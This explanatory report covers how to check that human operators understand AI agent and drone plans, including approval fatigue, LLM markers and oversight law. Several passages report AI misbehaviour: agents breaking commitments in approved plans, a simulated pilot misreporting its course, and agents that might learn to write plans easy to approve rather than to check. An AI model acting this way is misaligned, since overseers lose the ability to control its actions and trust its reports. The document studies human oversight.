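Small changes to a language model's instructions can greatly affect the marks it gives. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used language models to mark programming exams that two people had also marked. On an exam taken by 570 students, the two human markers differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, while the best model came within 1.64 points of their average. The researchers then told the models to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. Of 17 models with downloadable weights, 14 became far less accurate, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. The leading closed models became harsher but remained usable.

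On a second exam, the same instruction made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better, because most had been too generous. The researchers read the models' reasons for giving zero in two of the runs on the first exam, and found that 20 per cent of the reasons in one run and 43 per cent in the other listed work that deserved partial credit. Someone setting up a machine marker for teach-backs could easily write a similar instruction, such as "be strict and give no credit for vague answers". They should rerun the marker after any change to the wording, using answers that people have already marked, and check that its reasons match its verdicts.

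The model also needs the answer key. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution from one marker's instructions, the marker went from scoring slightly too low to scoring too high. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites similar evidence that language models tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. But with a reference, they may reject correct answers that it leaves out, so the key should include several acceptable wordings.

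When the teach-back is spoken, transcription errors can also affect the score. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites research in which advanced speech recognition got 10 to 15 per cent of words wrong in clinical conversations. Most of these errors are harmless, but transcribing "thirty per cent" as "thirteen" would change the operator's answer about the battery. A person should listen to the recording before failing anyone over a number.

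### What a pass proves

How much a pass proves depends on how often the check passes people who do not understand the plan, and on how many such people take it. Suppose that 70 per cent of operators understand a plan, and that the check passes 95 per cent of those who do and 30 per cent of those who do not. With 1,000 operators, the results would be:

| | Understand | Do not understand | Share of passes that are genuine |
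|---|---|---|---|
| Take the check | 700 | 300 | |
| Pass it | 665 | 90 | 665 of 755 (88%) |
| Also pass a second, independent check | 632 | 27 | 632 of 659 (96%) |

A pass therefore raises the probability that an operator understands the plan from 70 to about 88 per cent, so about one in eight operators who pass still don't understand it. A second check with the same rates raises the probability to about 96 per cent, but the two checks delay 68 of the 700 operators who do understand, or about 10 per cent.

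Better questions could work as well as a second check while holding up fewer operators who understand the plan. If the first check passed only 10 per cent of those who do not understand it, instead of 30, a single pass would raise the probability that an operator understands the plan to 96 per cent, and the check would hold up only 5 per cent of those who understand. Better briefings matter too. If only 40 per cent of operators understood the plan before the check, passing the original version would raise the probability to just 68 per cent.

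The 96 per cent figure for two checks also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that among operators who misunderstand the plan, those who pass the first check are no more likely than the others to pass the second. This is rarely true. An operator who wrongly expects the drone to hover when it loses its link can pass any number of checks that don't cover a lost link. If the answer key is wrong, operators who make the same mistake will pass every check based on it. An operator may also pass the second check by remembering a correction from the first.

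If 80 per cent of the operators who wrongly passed the first check also passed the second, 72 of them would remain instead of 27, and an operator who passed both would have only about a 90 per cent probability of understanding the plan. Having two language models mark the same answers does not solve this, since *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging several models cannot remove an error they share. A teach-back followed by prediction questions written by a different author is more likely to catch different mistakes.

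All these rates are invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own. It could, for example, brief volunteers on the search plan but leave out the lost-link rule, then count how many pass. About 80 volunteers would be enough to estimate a false-pass rate of 30 per cent to within ten percentage points.

### Scoring inserted errors

For inserted errors, dividing hits by the number of altered plans gives the hit rate, and dividing false alarms by the number of sound plans gives the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory combines the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that every plan gives the operator some impression that something is wrong, that this impression is stronger on average for faulty plans, and that the operator rejects a plan when the impression passes a certain threshold. The distance between the average impressions from faulty and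 sound plans, in standard deviations, is d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. An operator with 80 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell faulty plans from sound ones.

An operator with 95 per cent hits and 32 per cent false alarms also has a d′ of about 2.1. This operator is no better at recognising faults, only more inclined to reject. In Wright and colleagues' experiments with the RoboLeader agent, d′ for people who saw only the agent's suggestions, calculated from the averages, was about 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. The second group caught nearly twice as many errors, but was barely better at telling good advice from bad.

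When two operators have the same d′, which one is preferable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common faults are. If one plan in 1,000 is faulty, an operator with 80 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms will reject about 125 sound plans for every faulty one they catch. That may be acceptable if a second look takes a minute, but not if every rejection delays a search by an hour.

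### How little a few trials prove

An operator who finds four of five inserted errors has a hit rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. An operator who finds all five could still have a true rate as low as 48 per cent. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 66 and 90 per cent.

The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. An operator who rejects one of ten sound plans could have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so a d′ based on five altered plans and ten sound ones means very little. If the operator finds every fault or rejects no sound plans, the formula gives an infinite d′. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of plans of each kind, which makes the calculation possible but adds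 no evidence.

An operator would need to find 29 faults in a row for an organisation to be reasonably sure that they find more than 90 per cent of faults, because someone with a true rate of 90 per cent would do that less than 5 per cent of the time. Likewise, a machine marker should reject at least 29 wrong answers in a row before anyone trusts it to catch more than 90 per cent of them. Those answers should cover different wrong beliefs, because 29 rewordings of one wrong answer, such as "it hovers", would test only one belief.

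### Guessing

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but operators can guess the answers. An operator who guesses every answer has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least six out of ten true-or-false questions right. With four equally plausible options per question, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

When operators must get every critical item right, partial knowledge is a bigger problem than guessing every answer. An operator who guesses all four of the search drone's critical items, each with four options, has a 1 in 256 chance of passing. One who knows three of the items and guesses the lost-link rule has a 1 in 4 chance. Adding a second question about the lost link, set in a different situation, cuts this to about 1 in 16 if the operator guesses again.

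Some exams subtract a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer, so that guessing gains nothing on average. This corrects the total score but doesn't show which of an operator's right answers were guesses, so asking for a reason after each critical answer is more useful.

### What to do after a failure

Simply letting the operator try again is a poor response. Someone who does not understand the plan, has a 30 per cent chance of passing each time and learns nothing between attempts has a 66 per cent chance of passing within three attempts. In Möltner and colleagues' model, which also assumed no learning between attempts, allowing two retakes of each exam let more than half of the below-standard students through.

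An operator can understand the plan and still fail the check. In the example with 1,000 operators, 35 of the 245 who fail the first check understand the plan. The listener should therefore first ask the operator to explain the answer. If the wrong answer was a slip, a new question on the same item will usually confirm this within a minute.

If the operator has a wrong belief about the plan, the listener explains that part again and rechecks the operator's understanding, as in any teach-back. When several operators fail the same item, the plan may be too complicated. The planner could remove the 60-second wait that people forget by having the search drone fly home as soon as it loses the link, but then a brief dropout would end the search. The planner could instead leave out sector B, so that nobody has to check the fog there.

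If the plan has to stay as it is and the operator still cannot explain a critical item, someone else should take over. The replacement must pass the same check, even if they are more senior or have flown the drone for years. If nobody available can pass, the plan should not run. In the search for the missing walker, people could search sector A on foot while the planner prepares a shorter flight that the operator can explain.

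## Fitting the check into real operations

Operators usually have the most time to think about a plan before the system acts, and the least when something has gone wrong. An organisation that checks understanding every day has to fit the check to the time operators have and keep it from becoming a routine they can pass without thinking.

### When to check

The human-factors researcher Christopher Miller has argued that most explanation should happen outside busy periods. Operators need time and attention to take in an explanation, and they have little of either when a system is behaving unexpectedly. If the operator settled the goal, methods and exceptions during planning, a short message is enough during the mission. An operator who has already explained the search drone's lost-link rule will learn much more from the message "Link lost" than one who hasn't. A review after the mission can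 cover whatever there was no time to discuss.

The argument also applies to questions, since answering one takes at least as much attention as reading an explanation. But nobody can explain an unforeseen event in advance, and operators forget what they learned, so some checking has to happen later.

| When | What to check | Example from the search plan |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Rules that stay the same between missions, and the ability to spot faults | Freeze the simulator over C, cut the link and ask where the drone will be in two minutes |
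| Before a mission | The critical items in this plan | A teach-back of the whole flight, then prediction questions |
| During it | Only what matters for the next decision, at a quiet moment | While the drone photographs C, ask what it will do next without a command |
| After it | Differences between what the operator expected and what happened | Compare the flight with the operator's predictions from before take-off |
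| When the plan changes | The items that the change affects | Explain the new route home before the drone can use it |

Training can shorten the check before a mission but not replace it. The drone never has a fog sensor, so an operator can learn that once and answer a question about it every few months. The battery threshold and the route home may change with each flight, so the check before each mission still has to cover them.

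Questions during a mission are the hardest to justify. Moens and colleagues found that such questions can interfere with the work. A question can also be a hint, because an operator who hears the word "fog" may remember to check sector B.

The listener should write down the operator's predictions before take-off for use in the review afterwards, because people who know how a flight ended can easily believe they expected it.

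### Training people to work with an agent that fails

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether training helps people cope when an agent goes wrong. Thirty teams used a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed their pilot was a computer program. The pilot was really a person in another room, following a script.

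After training, each team flew five 40-minute missions, and the last four contained faults. Some faults affected equipment, such as a screen that lost its flight data. Others affected the pilot, which in one case flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course. The team had to notice this and raise the alarm.

Ten teams received basic training. Another ten received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example during the practice mission by sending or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten received calibration training, meant to give them realistic expectations. Researchers told these teams that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. During practice the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted the team to send their message again.

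| Result compared with basic training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming equipment faults | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overcoming the pilot's faults | Better (p = 0.024) | No improvement found |
| Photographing targets efficiently | Better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference |
| Offering information before a teammate asked | More often (p = 0.030) | No significant difference |
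| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment faults and calibration training to help with the pilot's faults, but neither prediction was right. Teams that heard about the pilot's limits kept more of their trust in it, but they did not handle its failures better. The trust result also rests on a single question, and a longer questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups.

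A briefing that lists a system's weaknesses is therefore probably not enough. Operators also need to practise exchanging information with the system, for example by asking the search drone for its position when something on the map looks odd. The evidence is limited because each group had only ten teams, and the coordination teams did not photograph targets significantly better than the calibration teams. Nobody in the experiment approved a plan or took a comprehension check, so the results can't show which kind of question belongs in training.

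### How people approve plans now

The best recent evidence on everyday approval comes from programmers, because many coding agents now present a plan before they change any files. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an 82 per cent approval rate for HULA, a coding tool that writes no code until an engineer approves its plan. Over two months in 2024, engineers at the software company Atlassian approved 433 of HULA's 527 plans. HULA wrote code for 376 of the approved plans. Engineers submitted only 95 of the results for review by colleagues, and 56 became part of the company's software.

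The 82 per cent approval rate does not measure how many engineers understood the plans they approved. It also does not measure how many plans they accepted without thought, because they could edit a plan first. In a survey of 109 users, only 41 per cent agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task, so some engineers may have approved plans they doubted and waited to see the code.

Interviews make that explanation more plausible. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the finished code line by line. Another skipped a section of a plan and later estimated reading it would have saved half an hour.

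*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found developers relying on their agents' plans. It is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They set limits for their agents, planned work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agents work, perhaps because the tasks were small. When reviewing results, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between."

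Some people skim the plan because they will inspect the result, while others inspect the plan and so only skim the result. An organisation with both habits could have two formal reviews, neither of them thorough. These interviews can't show how common either habit is, because 12 of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 participants worked for the same company and the agents they used are now more than a year old.

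#### Waypoint

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to focus people's attention on the parts of a plan that matter most. The agent must state what the plan excludes and what the agent could not inspect. It labels each important assumption by the evidence for it, gives reasons for unusual decisions, and lists tests that the finished work must pass. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the plan, or add a test. The agent then revises the plan and starts work only when the developer accepts it.

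Sixteen people, most of them professional developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other.

| Result | Ordinary planning mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
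| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| People who thought it gave them the better understanding | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Comprehension quiz | No significant difference | |

With Waypoint, people asked better questions about the plan and became more willing to let the agent proceed, but their quiz scores gave no evidence that they understood more. The quiz may have missed a real improvement, because it had only three questions and two were about the existing code rather than the plan. Even so, participants' opinions were again more favourable than their test results.

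Waypoint's list of assumptions could still be a useful starting point for an answer key. For each assumption the agent has no evidence for, it must either link to a test or state what happens if the assumption is false. The answer key's author needs similar information to decide whether an item is critical. Because the agent wrote the list, the author would have to check it against the code.

#### Robots

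Studies of robot planning also let people approve or edit plans without testing whether they understood them. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 35 people plan kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as clearing a table. Each person tried three interfaces, all of which included a simulation. One hid the plan, another showed its main steps, and the third let people inspect and edit every step.

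People felt more in control with the full interface than when the plan was hidden (3.50 compared with 3.15), and rated the system as more transparent (4.77 compared with 4.34). Showing only the main steps did not significantly change either rating. The full interface also took more effort to use than the steps-only one, and people did not complete significantly more of the task with it. Comprehension was not tested, so it is unclear whether the extra effort improved people's understanding or only made them feel they understood more.

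In *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026), seven volunteers directed two robot arms that take apart electric-car batteries. They typed what they wanted each arm to remove, checked the lists of steps the software produced, and pressed "Go". The researchers measured how long this took and how demanding it felt, and counted a plan as successful if the volunteer confirmed it matched their intention.

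This measure has a serious weakness because it counts a bad plan as a success when a volunteer overlooks the error. In a separate test on 600 requests, the best version of the software got the whole sequence right only 82.4 per cent of the time. The software also adds steps that the person did not request, such as removing a screw before the part beneath it, so a person can know exactly what they asked for without knowing why those steps are there. Asking "What would happen if the arm skipped this screw?" would test whether they know the reason in a few seconds.

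### How thorough the check should be

People already vary how carefully they review plans. Fourteen of the 16 participants in the Waypoint study said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one would switch to the quicker ordinary mode for a small bug fix. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads every line of code that will become part of a larger system, while another lets agents "run wild" on prototypes.

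A workable rule is to base the depth of the check on the worst plausible result of a misunderstanding, and to use a lighter check if someone could undo that result in time. If time is short, the check should happen at a different time but still cover as much.

| Worst plausible result | Can someone undo it? | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes, quickly | None for each plan, but an occasional inserted error | An agent renames files in a test copy of a database |
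| Costly | Yes, with effort | A prediction question for each critical item | An agent moves customer records that have a tested backup |
| Serious | No, or not in time | A teach-back and prediction questions, plus a second person to look for faults in the plan | An agent deletes the original records after copying them, or a drone flies near a rescue helicopter |

The second column is easy to get wrong. Before treating an action as reversible, the operator should be able to say who would reverse it, how, and whether they would notice the problem in time. An untested backup is a poor reason to skip a check, and an agent can delete a backup along with the data it protects. If the operator can't say all three, the action belongs in the last row.

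Waiting can also do harm, as in the search for the missing walker. The rescue team can prepare by keeping a standard search plan whose rules every operator has already explained in training. On the day, the operator needs to explain only what is new, such as the order of the sectors and the weather along the route home. If there isn't time even for that, the team can launch a simpler flight for which the operator has already passed the check, perhaps over sector A alone.

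During a flight, an unexpected change may leave no time for questions. The plan should therefore include a safe action that the drone takes until the operator has understood and approved the change. Returning home is often suitable, but not if there is fog on the route home.

### How a check stops working

A check can stay on the schedule long after it stops detecting misunderstandings. Its pass rate may even rise, so someone has to look for other signs that it no longer works.

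| What goes wrong | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operators memorise the answers | They pass familiar questions but fail new ones on the same item | Change the situation and the numbers each time |
| Operators stop paying attention | Reviews get faster and more inserted errors get through | Breaks, a change of task or retraining |
| An AI assistant writes the answers | Good written answers that the operator cannot defend aloud | A spoken check with a follow-up question |
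| The system asks for approval too often | Operators approve almost everything within seconds | Fewer requests, grouped by task |
| The plan changes after approval | The version that ran differs from the version the operator explained | Approval that covers one version only |

#### Memorised answers

An operator who has heard the same lost-link question 20 times can answer "on the fixed route home" without thinking about the drone. The simplest way to check for this is to ask some operators the usual question and others a new one about the same rule, such as what happens if the link returns after 45 seconds. If nearly everyone answers the usual question correctly but many get the new one wrong, operators have probably memorised the usual answer. The planner's simulator can generate new situations and the correct answers to them.

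No study appears to have examined this problem among operators who approve plans. The closest evidence comes from Buser and colleagues, who found that airport screeners' detection rates rose, which may partly reflect familiarity with the images. Like those images, the check's questions need to be replaced regularly.

#### Faster reviews and more missed errors

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complicated. They also suggest planting known errors. The two measures work best together, since an experienced operator may be faster because they know where to look. Shorter reviews are a problem if operators miss more of the planted errors, but there is no reason to slow down operators who still catch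 them.

Each operator sees too few inserted errors for a reliable individual score, so it is better to track the whole team's miss rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, or retraining when that rate rises. The airport study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes of heavy work supports regular breaks, but nobody seems to have tested how long operators can review plans before needing one.

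Keeping these records can itself cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work in order to score well. If managers reward long reviews, operators can leave a plan open without reading it. The results should go to whoever designs the check and the work schedule, and should not affect an operator's pay.

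#### Answers written by an AI assistant

An operator who has to type an explanation can paste the plan into a language model and submit the output, which may be excellent even if the operator doesn't understand the plan. To check, a listener can ask what one of the answers means for the operator's own job, while the operator has no access to the plan or the language model. This makes it unnecessary to identify such answers by their style, a risky method that could lead to accusations against operators who happen to write well.

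This remedy is based on reasoning, not on experiments with operators. It allows operators to study a long plan with an assistant, provided they close the assistant before the check.

#### Too many requests

One person Felder and colleagues interviewed said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. A comprehension check could easily make it worse. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and each check takes three minutes, the operator spends two hours a day answering questions. If only four of those requests are for actions that could do lasting harm, checking just those four for ten minutes each would take 40 minutes and allow a much better check.

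Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act without asking, and presenting related actions together. Waypoint similarly treats each assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. This avoids a long series of clicks, but an operator who says nothing about an assumption may never have read it, so critical items should still require an answer. The Waypoint study compared two complete ways of working, so it doesn't show how much people benefited from fewer confirmations.

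#### Plans that change

An operator may approve one version of a plan and supervise another. Even repeating a request can produce a different plan. Six participants in Schroder and colleagues' study reported that similar instructions to the robot had led to different plans, which frustrated them.

The approval should therefore apply to one numbered version, and the system should run only that version. When the plan changes, software can list the differences between the two versions, and the operator then explains the affected items. Felder and colleagues likewise recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. If an agent needs to adjust its steps as it works, the plan should specify which changes it may make without asking, so that the operator approves those limits as well as the steps.

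An agent can also depart from a plan that has not changed. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans that participants accepted, then checked whether they kept 51 specific commitments that participants had asked for during review. Agents kept 31 of 33 commitments in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. One Waypoint agent sorted a list using a method that the plan had explicitly ruled out.

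All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, including one that lacked the planned web and mobile changes, so passing the tests didn't guarantee that the agent had followed the plan. The figures don't prove that Waypoint made agents follow plans more closely, because the two sets of commitments differed in kind. But they show why someone should compare the record of what the system did with the plan as the operator explained it, especially before using the same agent for something riskier.

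### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures have a deeper cause, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator practises less and loses touch with the situation, but must still step in for the unusual cases, which require the most skill.

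According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents add to the problem because they produce more information than a person can follow and repeatedly ask for approval. Tired users rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the next agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than easy to check. They present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a working system.

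They recommend that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI, and record their own decision before seeing the agent's. A drone operator could plan one search a month by hand. This would be slower than using the planner, but the operator would have to work out how much battery the flight home needs.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but add that a tired person may not read them and that no display can fix a badly designed shift. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends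 on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that current rules already require oversight.

A stronger objection to their central claim is that much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. This suggests that people lose skills they stop practising, but not that overseeing a system weakens those skills. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study inspected images for a living, and their detection rates showed no steady decline, though familiar images and immediate feedback may have helped.

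Felder and colleagues cite research that fits the argument better, in which people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents came to approve more of it and comment less. But reviewers would also do this if the agents' code had improved. Planting errors in the code could help distinguish the two explanations, because reviewers who approve more because the agents are better should still catch as many planted errors as before.

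The skills that matter may also differ from those that automation erodes. The search drone's operator can forget how to plan an efficient route and still know that the drone cannot detect fog. Some loss of skill is acceptable as long as the operator can still explain the critical items and recognise a plan that gets them wrong.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such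 a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article requires anyone to test whether an operator understands a particular plan. The search drone's operator could know its general capabilities well, as Article 14 envisages, and still not know which route it will take home today. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize oversight rules for listing what overseers must be able to do but including little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision. The US rules for nuclear reactor operators go further by requiring applicants to pass an examination, but it covers the job as a whole.

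The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Organisations should confirm which date applies to their systems.

An organisation covered by Article 14 could use comprehension checks as part of its evidence that oversight works. For each approval, it would need to keep the version of the plan, the answer key, and the operator's first and final answers, because a signature alone would show only who approved the plan.
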